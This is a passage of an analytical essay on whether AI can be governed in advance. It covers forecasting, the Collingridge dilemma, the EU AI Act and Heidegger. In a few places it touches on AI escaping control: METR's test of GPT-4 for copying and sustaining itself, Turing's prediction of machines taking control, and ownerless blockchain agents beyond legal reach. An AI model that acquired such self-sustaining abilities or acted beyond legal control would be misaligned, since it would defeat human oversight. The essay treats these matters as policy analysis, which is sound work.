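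4. A reasonable precautionary rule requires some evidence of possible harm before anyone restricts a technology.
5. That evidence will not be available until the technology is already on the point of causing a disconnection.

Therefore precaution cannot flag the dangerous technology in time.

Roden includes the fourth step because a stricter rule against everything with uncertain long-term effects would ban almost every decision, including the decision to give up a technology. He supports the fifth step with a historical example. In the nineteenth century, George Boole and Gottlob Frege developed systems of formal logic that computer scientists later used to design programming languages. No forecaster at the time could have predicted that such abstract work would have an immense effect on the world. Roden thinks people today are no better at predicting what current research will lead to.

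Unprecedented events can sometimes be predicted, so the second step needs more than novelty to show that disconnections are impossible to infer. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in 1942, they measured neutrons as they added layers of graphite and uranium, and used the measurements to predict which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction. Roden could reply, correctly, that physicists had a good theory of neutrons and that nobody has a comparable theory of artificial minds. But then disconnections are unpredictable because of gaps in current science, which researchers may fill, and not simply because they are new.

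The fifth step is also doubtful, because Roden's own definition suggests what to look for. People can test whether an AI system is able to copy itself to new computers, pay for them and keep itself running, even if they have no idea what its experiences would be like. In 2023 the research group that later became METR tested GPT-4 for abilities of this kind and found that it lacked them. Some people also gave warnings long before there was anything to test. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would eventually take control, and Vinge's essay was itself a warning, whereas nobody warned about Boole's algebra. Roden could fairly call these warnings guesses, but the rule he considers reasonable does not require conclusive evidence.

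Roden allows that a disconnection could be gradual and slow compared with a human lifetime, which would give people years to respond to the first signs. His argument against precaution therefore depends on the disconnection being fast as well as unforeseeable. Self-improving AI is the best candidate for a fast disconnection, so the argument is stronger for AI than for most of the other technologies he considers.

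### Whether people must make posthumans to judge them

Roden thinks people have a duty to consider whether the posthumans they might create would live good or bad lives, but he also thinks people may be unable to do so. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, software agents run an economy too fast for conscious minds to follow and break up inhabited planets for more "productive" uses. A novelist can stipulate that this outcome is dreadful, but if real posthumans differed from people as much as people differ from other primates, perhaps nobody could judge their lives fairly.

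Roden thinks people could come to understand posthumans. Once people had observed one disconnection, they could predict others of the same type, and beings who thought in both human and posthuman ways might interpret between the two. He concludes that people have an interest in helping to create posthumans, or in becoming posthuman themselves, because only then could anyone evaluate them.

But not knowing AI's effects is also a reason not to proceed, just as most people won't eat a mushroom when eating it is the only way to find out whether it is poisonous.

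Taking a risk to learn something is worthwhile mainly when people can act on what they learn. Suppose a posthuman future is equally likely to be 10 points better or 10 points worse than the present. If people could create it, observe it and go back, losing 1 point in the process, the experiment would be worth 4.5 points on average, because they would gain 10 half the time and lose 1 the other half. If they could not go back, it would be worth nothing on average, although they would learn just as much. Roden also accepts that some disconnections could quickly wipe out humanity. That loss would be far greater than 10 points, and no human would be left to learn anything. Jonas would have refused to take such a risk, whatever the odds.

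Roden points out that giving up technology could be disastrous too, because people depend on it. This is a good argument against abandoning technology in general, but people could keep nearly all of it and still decline to build machines that can operate without people. Part of his conclusion is also cautious, saying that trying to create posthumans is compatible with a reasonable precautionary rule, and that people have an interest in it where it is likely to make posthumans easier to understand. He could therefore support small, reversible steps, which would be sensible but also roughly what a cautious regulator would ask for.

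The duty to evaluate posthumans also depends on the prospect that people will make some. A couple who decide against having children do not need to work out how to raise them. Someone who thinks posthumans are coming whatever anyone does will find Roden's conclusion more persuasive, but has already accepted premise 2.

### Turning an "if" into a "then"

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticises a pattern of thinking about the future that he found in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. A writer begins with something that might become possible, comes to treat it as a fact, and concludes that it needs attention now.

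Nordmann accepts that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But some enthusiasts treat anyone who questions anti-ageing research today as complicit in murder, without asking whether the research is likely to work. Nordmann contrasts this with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water in a few decades if global warming continues. People who hear that warning ask whether the trend will continue and how they could stop it, which are questions about the present.

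He thinks the mistake wastes scarce ethical concern on incredible futures, and that it depends on credulity. An article in *The Guardian* described a future of routine brain implants and life expectancies of 110 within 30 years. It said this was not far-fetched, because it was the most conservative of several scenarios then under discussion.

Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, argues that people can prepare for surprises in the world they know, as firefighters do when they train for a plane crashing into a nuclear power plant, but cannot anticipate a world that new technology has transformed. The people living in that world will have changed along with their technology and will judge it by different values, so in his view it would be paternalistic to judge it for them now. He also warns that people who concentrate on the future can miss present developments.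 Policymakers were slow to notice fracking, an old idea, because they expected the energy of the future to come from the latest science.

The charge of paternalism is too broad, because it would also apply to parents and legislatures, who constantly make decisions that shape the values of the people who will live with the results. Moreover, a law that prevents a catastrophe leaves future people free to hold whatever values they like. Nordmann thinks people should imagine better worlds and work towards them without treating what they imagine as a forecast. Guston has nonetheless worried that an "ethical ostrich" who looks only at the present may help perpetuate its injustices.

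Nordmann's examples from 2007 show how hard it is to tell which possibilities to ignore. One was the argument that people should prepare for an age of abundance because molecular manufacturing might arrive within 20 to 50 years. Another was a proposal to change criminal law to hold machines responsible for their actions if they became more autonomous. Nineteen years later there are still no molecular factories, but AI agents have taken part in a cyberattack on a company, and lawyers need to work out who is responsible. Following Nordmann's advice would have saved time on the first question but left people unprepared for the second.

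His criticism does apply to Roden, who begins by claiming that posthumans *could* result from present technology and ends by claiming that people have an interest in making them.

### The technological horizon

The philosopher Seth Lazar defends anticipation by keeping it conditional. He asks which hazards and opportunities would arise, given present institutions, if AI systems gained abilities that today's systems might plausibly develop, rather than forecasting AI's overall effects. Architects reason the same way when they put fire exits in a building without predicting that it will burn down.

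Lazar recommends this method only within what he calls the *technological horizon*, the range of possible futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about AI and society today. People who also imagine a completely different society have too many uncertainties to deal with, and those who imagine a purely hypothetical AI cannot influence how anyone builds it.

Lazar's main example in 2025 was AI agents that carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. He thought they might stall for years, match a competent computer user or far surpass people, and his argument didn't require knowing which. A few large companies already have great power over the platforms that people use online, so he expected agents on those platforms to concentrate power further. He presented this as one tendency that people could counteract, not as a prediction.

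Lazar cites research on discriminatory algorithms as evidence that anticipation works. Researchers demonstrated that decision-making systems trained on data would be biased against disadvantaged minorities if companies used them carelessly. They also proposed ways to reduce the bias and campaigned against systems that nobody could fix. The harm has so far been less severe than readers of this research might have feared, and Lazar gives the researchers much of the credit. They may well deserve it, but he does not compare what happened with what would have happened without their work. A study comparing similar organisations that did and did not adopt the researchers' methods would be better evidence.

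Lazar thinks anticipation is especially important when four conditions hold:

- The technology is progressing rapidly.
- The gap between a research discovery and its widespread use could be short.
- The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
- People have ways to influence the outcome in advance.

He argues that AI meets all four conditions, although he admits that the second is contentious. New technologies often spread slowly, which would give people time to wait and see, but AI companies can deliver a new model to hundreds of millions of users in a software update. He thinks AI meets the fourth condition unusually well. Ethicists can advise on whether to allow human cloning but have little influence over how it works, whereas developers can design an AI system to behave in different ways.

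Lazar is less sure about *transformative AI*, meaning AI that rapidly changes almost every part of society and has unprecedented abilities that nobody can yet describe in detail. He thinks looking beyond the horizon, where few rules constrain speculation, is generally a bad strategy. He suspects that transformative AI lies within the horizon, but says that reasonable experts disagree. He thinks the answer depends on whether transformative AI will develop from systems like today's, and whether the rest of the world will still look much as it does now when it arrives.

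He suggests that a fairly safe approach is to examine the futures AI companies say they want. A company might aim to build a safe superintelligence without considering how citizens would control it. Even if it worked exactly as intended, people could lose the ability to govern themselves.

So far the evidence supports Lazar's view that future systems will resemble today's, since the agents of 2026 are still language models that companies improve through reinforcement learning. It is more doubtful that the rest of the world will stay stable if AI speeds up its own development. How far ahead people can foresee depends on how fast things change. Suppose people can reason usefully about AI software up to 16 times as good as today's. If software doubles in quality every six months, they can foresee its effects two years ahead. If it doubles every six weeks, they can foresee them only about six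 months ahead, which is less time than many legislatures take to pass a law.

Lazar's method answers premise 3 within the horizon, however close that is, but Roden's worry still applies beyond it. A claim about what an agent would do if it were radically unlike anything people know is still conditional, but nobody has much evidence for it.

### How forecasts of AI have fared

In 2022 a large tournament collected forecasts about threats to humanity from 169 people. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 of 172 questions to be settled. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened in AI.

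| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depended on the same progress in language models, so the forecasters probably made one large mistake rather than four separate ones.

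The same forecasters were too optimistic about how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes, 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' forecast was higher still. Across all the questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended existing trends. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no relationship between how accurate people were on these questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. The results therefore offer little help in deciding whose view of the long-term risks to trust.

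Still, somebody had thought of an AI winning a gold medal and written a question about it. Guston's method requires people to consider a range of plausible futures, and this was one they had considered. The forecasters mistakenly thought it was much further away.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published enough forecasts for readers to see how they changed. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in *AI 2027* how AI might progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, that measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%.

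Their expected dates then moved closer. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had changed little and that they felt "somewhat more confident".

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all predicted in November that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Before November, even Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

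The main reason was METR's study of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, based on a combined score on many tests. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even under the group's most aggressive model.

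The figure of 1.7 is uncertain. When METR tried other assumptions about how hard the tests were, its estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of only 1.08, which would hardly justify changing a forecast. 凤凰网 notes that METR left some of the supporting evidence out of the public version of its report.

Lifland and his colleagues deserve credit for publishing numbers that could embarrass them and for trying to find out why their model had failed. But a government that had based its plans on their August forecast would have had to revise those plans in November. Nobody can yet say whether the new forecast is better, because 2027 has not begun. Even then, the result may be hard to interpret because Lifland and his colleagues want AI companies to pause. If no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, they may have been wrong about the technology or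 may have helped persuade people to slow it down.

AI systems are also becoming good forecasters themselves. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus, a website where people and programs predict future events. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier they had won by about 20 points. The best people still had an advantage, since four of the professionals individually beat every bot. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes how he changed his mind after arguing in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. (He has been working with a company that makes forecasting bots.)

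Cheap, skilled forecasting bots could help regulators a good deal. An agency could ask them thousands of conditional questions about a proposed rule and update the answers every day. But bots that match professional forecasters on questions resolved within months may not do well on questions about radical change, where skilled people have made large mistakes. Popper's argument also applies to calculating machines, so a bot cannot predict next year's discoveries any more than a person can.

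### A capability, its date and its effects

People who say that nobody saw AI coming often fail to distinguish what AI systems will be able to do, when they will be able to do it, and how society will change as a result. Forecasters have often been right about abilities. Turing, Good and Vinge all described machines more capable than people decades before anyone could build them. Forecasters have done much worse on dates, as the 2022 tournament shows.

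Social effects are even harder to foresee, because they depend on how people respond. Lazar gives several examples of forecasts that proved too simple. Early critics of the internet expected it to trap people in echo chambers, and after language models became capable, some commentators predicted that synthetic content would by itself destroy democratic institutions. These forecasters were right that the technology could be used in such ways, but they paid too little attention to what else people would do with it.

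Premise 3 is therefore plausible for the full social effects of AI and for the dates of major advances, but much weaker for abilities and for particular hazards. Governments and companies can do a lot without knowing dates. OpenAI could promise to halt development at the "Critical" level of hacking ability without predicting when a model would reach it. Governments can also prepare for a social effect without knowing whether it will happen. A finance ministry, for example, can decide now who would pay for people's benefits if AI put millions out of work.

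## The argument that control comes too early or too late

The fourth premise of the case against anticipatory governance is that if people cannot foresee AI's bad effects, they will be too late to correct them once they appear. David Collingridge called this the dilemma of control in *The social control of technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and once people can see the need, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

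The dilemma combines an information problem with a power problem. Early on, people know too little about a technology's effects to control it well. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that young technologies are still changing and their effects become clear only once people have built them into products, spread them widely and come to rely on them. A company can test whether a chatbot gives a pupil the right answer, but not what will happen to schools when every pupil has one.

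Later, people know more but have less power to act, because the technology has become entrenched. So much depends on it that changing it is slow and costly.

### How a technology becomes entrenched

Leaded petrol is a good example of a technology that became hard to control once it was widely used. In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Refiners invested in leaded fuel, car makers designed more powerful engines that needed it, and drivers got used to the performance. The company that sold the additive paid for much of the research into whether it was safe. When the United States began to phase lead out in the 1970s, it therefore faced sunk costs, millions of engines that depended on the fuel, drivers' habits and an industry with a lot to lose. It did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell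 it for cars, stopped in 2021.

This history fits the power problem better than the information problem. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924. The next year the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed the harm. But a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. So people sometimes foresee a harm while change is still easy but fail to persuade those who could prevent it.

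Entrenchment can also end, as it did with leaded fuel. American exhaust rules led car makers to fit catalytic converters. Leaded fuel ruins these converters, so demand for it shrank as people replaced their old cars.

Collingridge thought his dilemma could be solved, but he doubted that better forecasting would solve it. He wanted people to choose technologies whose faults they could correct cheaply. Many who cite him overlook this. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation mention the dilemma often but engage much less with his work.

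According to *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), the dilemma depends on assumptions about time, knowledge and power. Roughly, a technology must have an early stage and a late one, people must learn its effects mainly in the late stage, and by then those who might have changed it must no longer be able to. Leaded petrol is an exception to the assumption about knowledge, and aviation is an exception to the one about power. Flying was already a large industry when Congress created a federal aviation regulator in 1958. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) reports that someone who boarded an American or Canadian flight in 1959 had a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a fatal crash, compared with about 1 in 29 million in recent years.

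Eguiluz and colleagues give regulation much of the credit, although better engines and instruments must have helped too. Aviation regulators also had an advantage because a crash is obvious, kills a limited number of people and leaves wreckage to study. Some harms from AI might build up too slowly to notice or be too large to recover from.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a useful test of the dilemma because legislators began writing it before most people had used a chatbot and are still changing it. The dates below come mainly from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

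| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council, which represents national governments, agrees its position |
| 9 December 2023 | The Council and the Parliament agree on a text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
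| 27 July 2026 | An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products begin (originally 2 August 2027) |

The 2021 proposal classified AI systems by use. It treated scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan as high-risk, and gave extra duties to companies that sell systems for these purposes. This approach works badly for a model that can do all three and also write poetry. The Council's version, which came six days after ChatGPT's release, had some provisions on general-purpose AI but left most of the details for later. The final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models. Companies must document these models, and those with the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks.

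The 2021 drafters had therefore missed something important, which legislators added before adopting the law. They were partly lucky, because the text was still under negotiation when ChatGPT appeared. But the EU can also amend a finished law fairly quickly. The Digital Omnibus took effect about eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025.

The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems only six days before the first would have begun. The Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The duties were postponed because, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would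 enforce the rules. The Commission had requested the standards in May 2023. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard.

These problems arose because the EU misjudged how long its own institutions would take, not because it failed to foresee what AI would do. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticizes both the Act and the Omnibus. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and gave the EU more time.

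A delay of 16 months also lets companies exempt more systems from the rules. If a company puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Many of these exemptions will probably be short, because software companies change their products often, but the exemption gives companies a reason not to improve old products.

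The Omnibus tightened the law too. It banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Agence Europe connects the ban to a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the ban as the ninth prohibition, in effect from December 2026, less than seven months after negotiators agreed on it. The correction was quick, but legislators could have acted before the scandal. In 2023, the year before they adopted the Act, girls in Almendralejo, Spain, found that classmates were sharing AI-generated nude pictures of them.

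The postponement is weak evidence for premise 4, because the official reasons for it did not include AI having become too entrenched to regulate. The talk around the Omnibus of protecting Europe's competitiveness fits the power problem better, since it suggests that legislators worried strict rules would hurt an industry they wanted to grow.

### What experts expected in 2024

Two years before the postponement, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues asked experts on European AI policy what would keep the law from going out of date (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They used a *policy Delphi*, a survey in several rounds meant to bring out disagreements about policy as well as agreement. They invited 203 people and got answers from 29, mostly academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks and campaign groups. Twenty-two people answered in the first round and 19 in the second, with 12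 answering in both. The experts rated statements on five-point scales and explained their answers in writing.

In the first round, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that over the next ten years AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up. While 86% considered strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable, only 28% thought it likely. Ojanen and colleagues call this a gap between desirability and probability, and they found it again when they asked about citizen participation.

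In the second round, 12 out of 18 experts said that giving authorities enough resources to enforce the AI Act was very important to making it last. Only nine thought regulatory sandboxes were at least somewhat important, although EU policymakers often present these supervised trials as a way to keep up with technology. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the Act's fate depends more on whether governments pay for enforcement and keep supporting it than on how well legislators drafted it.

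The sample is small, with only two industry respondents in the first round and one in the second, and people who work on AI policy may be inclined to think that it needs more money. Ojanen and colleagues reply that companies also want predictable enforcement, which is plausible, but one industry respondent is too few to confirm it. Still, the conclusion has held up well so far. The duties for high-risk systems were delayed because standards and authorities were not ready, not because the definitions in the Act were wrong.

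In the written answers, one expert wrote that people take up AI faster than anyone can understand its impact, and that democracies decide slowly because they have to consult everyone. Another rejected the idea that law must keep pace with technology. On this view, a law states what a society values, and new technologies have to fit it. For example, a rule against discrimination in hiring still applies when employers start using a new kind of software.

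If the experts were right about enforcement, the power problem depends partly on regulators' budgets. With 500 inspectors, a regulator may be able to control an industry that it could not control with 20.

### How entrenched AI is in 2026

Judging by use alone, AI looks very entrenched. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September. Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The first figure is weekly and the second monthly, and many people use both companies' products.

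But AI can be popular without being entrenched. How entrenched it is depends on how much would go wrong if people had to stop using it. When an American government order took two of Anthropic's models out of use for almost three weeks in June 2026, customers could switch to other models. Individual models therefore do not seem very entrenched. AI as a whole may be much more so, because a company that has replaced its customer service staff with AI cannot rehire and train them in a week. This has not been tested, because people have never lost access to all the leading models at once.

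Money can also entrench a technology, even among people who never use it. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing to pay for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and thought share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected. A government that wanted to restrict AI severely would have to consider how that might affect banks and pension funds. However, the crash that worried the Bank could also make AI less entrenched, by leaving companies unable to pay for more data centres.

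In a later book, *The Management of Scale* (1992), Collingridge described what makes a technology inflexible: large units, long lead times, high capital costs and a need for special infrastructure. AI data centres fit this description well, but the software that runs in them is much easier to change. The United States had to wait for drivers to replace millions of engines, but OpenAI can alter how ChatGPT behaves for every user in a single update. Open-weight models are an exception, because their developers publish the numbers that make up the model and nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

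### Whether AI can be "legalized later"

Collingridge thought late control was expensive. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that for AI it will be impossible. Technology companies have often gone ahead where the law was unclear and obtained approval afterwards. Scott Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, thinks this pattern will break down because autonomous AI cannot be "legalized later". His argument runs roughly as follows:

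1. Companies develop AI lawfully, or by using loopholes, in the hope of large profits.
2. Governments, businesses and the public build AI into their work until it is very hard to withdraw.
3. AI agents begin to act independently of the people who made them.
4. The law controls behaviour by holding legal persons responsible and threatening them with sanctions, but an AI agent is not a legal person and does not fear punishment.

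Therefore, by the time people need the law to control AI, it will be unable to do so.

Veitch calls the result *a-legality*, the philosopher Hans Lindahl's term for conduct that the law can classify as neither legal nor illegal. A court can decide whether a company broke the law by copying books to train a model, but Veitch thinks no court can sensibly ask whether an autonomous agent's later actions broke the law. He expects authoritarian states to do no better, because they cannot imprison an agent or appeal to its patriotism.

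The fourth step is the weakest. Veitch compares applying the law to AI with reading a criminal statute to a horse, but courts have for centuries made owners pay for the damage their horses do. The EU's new ban works similarly. A company breaks it by selling a system that will foreseeably produce the forbidden images and lacks adequate safeguards, whatever the system can understand. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, observes that AI mostly changes activities that existing jurisdictions already cover. He wants rules to ensure that people can always trace an AI system's actions back to a person, a company or a state.

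Veitch's argument is stronger for agents that have no owner. He cites research on agents that control their own money and run on blockchains, which are records kept jointly by many computers. These agents still need somebody's hardware, but it may be spread over dozens of countries.

The second step is more convincing, and it does not depend on a-legality. Veitch points out that governments buy from AI companies, for surveillance and defence among other things, which makes them reluctant to regulate those companies. He also predicts that AI companies will become too big to fail, so that taxpayers will have to rescue them as they rescued the banks in 2008. This is the power problem again, with governments among those who depend on the technology. It is a serious worry, but it does not show that control becomes impossible, since governments also made the banks hold more capital after rescuing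 them.

Eguiluz and colleagues disagree, writing that the dilemma "emerges from human decisions and institutional frameworks" and is not a constant of nature. This seems right about entrenchment. A hospital that buys an AI system to read scans can keep enough radiologists to manage without it, or it can dismiss them and find in five years that it has no alternative. It can make this choice before anyone knows whether the system has a serious fault, so limiting dependence does not require foresight.

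However, the people who make such choices are often not the ones who will suffer from them. Chesterman makes this objection to Matthijs Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), which rejects pessimism about governing AI and calls on "us" to do better. He says that a few private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Those companies profit when customers come to depend on them. He adds that governments still have formidable power over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves, so they could limit entrenchment if they wanted to, though it is less certain that they will want to.

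### How self-augmentation would shorten the time available

People can control a technology in time if they can learn its effects and pass a rule before it becomes entrenched. The table gives four invented cases, with all times in months:

| Case | Learning the effects | Passing a rule | Becoming entrenched | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | 18 | 12 | 36 | 6 |
| Fast adoption | 18 | 12 | 18 | −12 |
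| Fast adoption, faster research on effects | 9 | 12 | 18 | −3 |
| Fast adoption, faster research and faster lawmaking | 9 | 8 | 18 | 1 |

If AI speeds up its own development, useful new systems will arrive more often, and businesses may come to depend on each of them sooner. AI can also help researchers study its effects, but some effects take a fixed time to appear. For example, nobody can find out within a year how ten years with an AI companion changes a child. Lawmaking is slow for reasons that better software won't remove, such as the need to hear from everyone affected. Self-augmentation would therefore tend to shorten the time it takes for a system to become entrenched more than the time it takes to study its effects or pass laws about it.

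If companies replace their AI models every few months, they can correct the design each time, and no single model may last long enough to become entrenched. People would instead become dependent on AI through the arrangements around the models, such as contracts, debts and the loss of staff. A regulator might then find it easy to change how AI behaves but very hard to reduce how much people use it.

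Rapid adoption does not by itself show that self-augmentation has shortened the time available for control. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, before AI was doing much of the research at leading companies. A simpler explanation is that anyone with a phone could try it for free. To show that self-augmentation was responsible, researchers would have to compare successive generations of AI. For each generation, they would record when many organisations could no longer easily do without it and when there was good evidence about a harm the researchers had specified beforehand. If dependence began to arrive before the evidence as AI took over more of the research, that would support the pessimists.

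Another sign would be regulators finding that a system breaks the law but leaving it running because too many people rely on it. Some of Ojanen and colleagues' experts thought something like this had already happened. They said ChatGPT was hardly compatible with European data protection law and criticised the authorities for failing to act. But Italy's data protection authority did act in March 2023, and OpenAI had to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks while it made changes. If regulators did not suspend a system after an equally serious breach in 2027 because hospitals and ministries could not work without it, premise 4 would look much stronger.

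## The argument that managing technology deepens its hold

The fifth premise of the case against anticipatory governance is that managing technology deepens the problem it is meant to solve. On this view, a government that foresees a harm from AI and passes a rule in time to prevent it has still made things worse. The premise comes mainly from Martin Heidegger, who thought the urge to control technology was part of what is wrong with the modern age.

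### Heidegger's argument

Heidegger, in *The Question Concerning Technology*, which began as a lecture in 1953, starts from the ordinary view that technology is a means to human ends. He calls this view correct, even for jet aircraft and power stations, but thinks it misses what matters most. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People usually regard technology as a means.
2. People who regard it as a means want to master it, and the more it seems to escape their control, the more urgently they want to.
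3. But modern technology is also a way of seeing, in which everything appears as a resource for people to order, store and use.
4. The wish to master technology belongs to this way of seeing, because it treats technology as one more thing to put in order.

Therefore better management cannot free people from the technological outlook, and tends to strengthen it.

Heidegger calls this outlook *Gestell*, translated as *enframing*. His best-known example is the Rhine. An old wooden bridge joined the banks and left the river as it was, but the engineers of a hydroelectric plant treat the river as a supplier of water pressure. A forester may walk the same paths as his grandfather, but he now works for an industry that needs cellulose to make paper. Heidegger noticed that people had begun to talk about "human resources", and he feared they would come to see themselves as stock too.

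Even if all four steps are true, they don't show that management strengthens the outlook, just as coughing is a symptom of a cold but doesn't make it worse. In *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, the American philosopher Iain Thomson (2025) gives part of the missing explanation. He thinks the pressure to fix each problem immediately leaves people no time to examine the outlook that keeps producing such problems. They fix the problems and may unknowingly reinforce the cause, which he calls the "optimization imperative", the drive to get the most for the least.

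This claim is about how people form habits, so evidence could count for or against it. Thomson gives illustrations, but he does not show that people in heavily regulated societies reflect less. A regulator's office might even be one of the few places where someone's job is to ask what a technology is for.

### A danger that safety would not remove

Heidegger worried more about how technology changes people's thinking than about accidents or machines that escape control. The threat, he wrote, "does not come in the first instance from the potentially lethal machines". In a 1955 speech in Messkirch, he predicted that engineers would tame atomic energy, and said that a far greater danger would remain if there were no third world war. He feared that people would come to accept *calculative thinking*, in which they work out how to get definite results from given conditions, as the only kind of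 thinking, and so lose *meditative thinking*, in which they ask what all the planning means.

A follower of Heidegger should therefore worry most about an AI whose safeguards all work. It might obey perfectly, harm nobody and arrange each person's day so efficiently that people could no longer imagine any standard except efficiency. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman fear that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI, but Heidegger's concern would remain even if people kept control.

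It is hard to accept that this danger is worse than a nuclear war, because people who survive with a narrow view of the world can still change their minds. Thomson answers that the narrowing could become permanent, for instance if people edited their own genes and lost the capacity to see things differently. That would be a terrible loss, but a law on genetic engineering might help to prevent it.

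Heidegger also said in 1955 that no group of statesmen, scientists or business leaders could "brake or direct" history in the atomic age. If he meant that particular technologies can't be controlled, he was wrong, since governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons and phased out CFCs. He may have meant only that no conference could vote to end enframing, his term for the technological outlook. He denied that enframing was "a fate that compels", so his work gives little support to the strong claim that anticipatory governance is futile.

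### Scores, audits and AI that supervises AI

Much of AI governance fits Heidegger's description. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used software to score childcare benefit applications for risk of error, and the software treated foreign nationality as a sign of higher risk. Officials wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayments, though harsh laws and human decisions were also to blame. One obvious remedy is a fairer score that ignores nationality. Heidegger's argument helps explain why people think of that remedy first and why it is incomplete, since officials would still treat each family as a quantity of risk. But a family that avoids bankruptcy because of the fairer score has gained something important, and Heidegger's argument gives no reason to deny it.

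Audits are similarly limited, because the auditor doesn't have to consider whether software should rank people at all. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get a bias audit every year. The auditor divides the rate at which a tool selects each group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 20% of women and 25% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1, even though it didn't assess their qualifications.

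However, the law's most obvious problem was that it let employers judge for themselves whether it covered their software, so nobody could tell how many were breaking it. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18, but they couldn't tell how many of the others were required to publish one. The city could fix this problem with better drafting.

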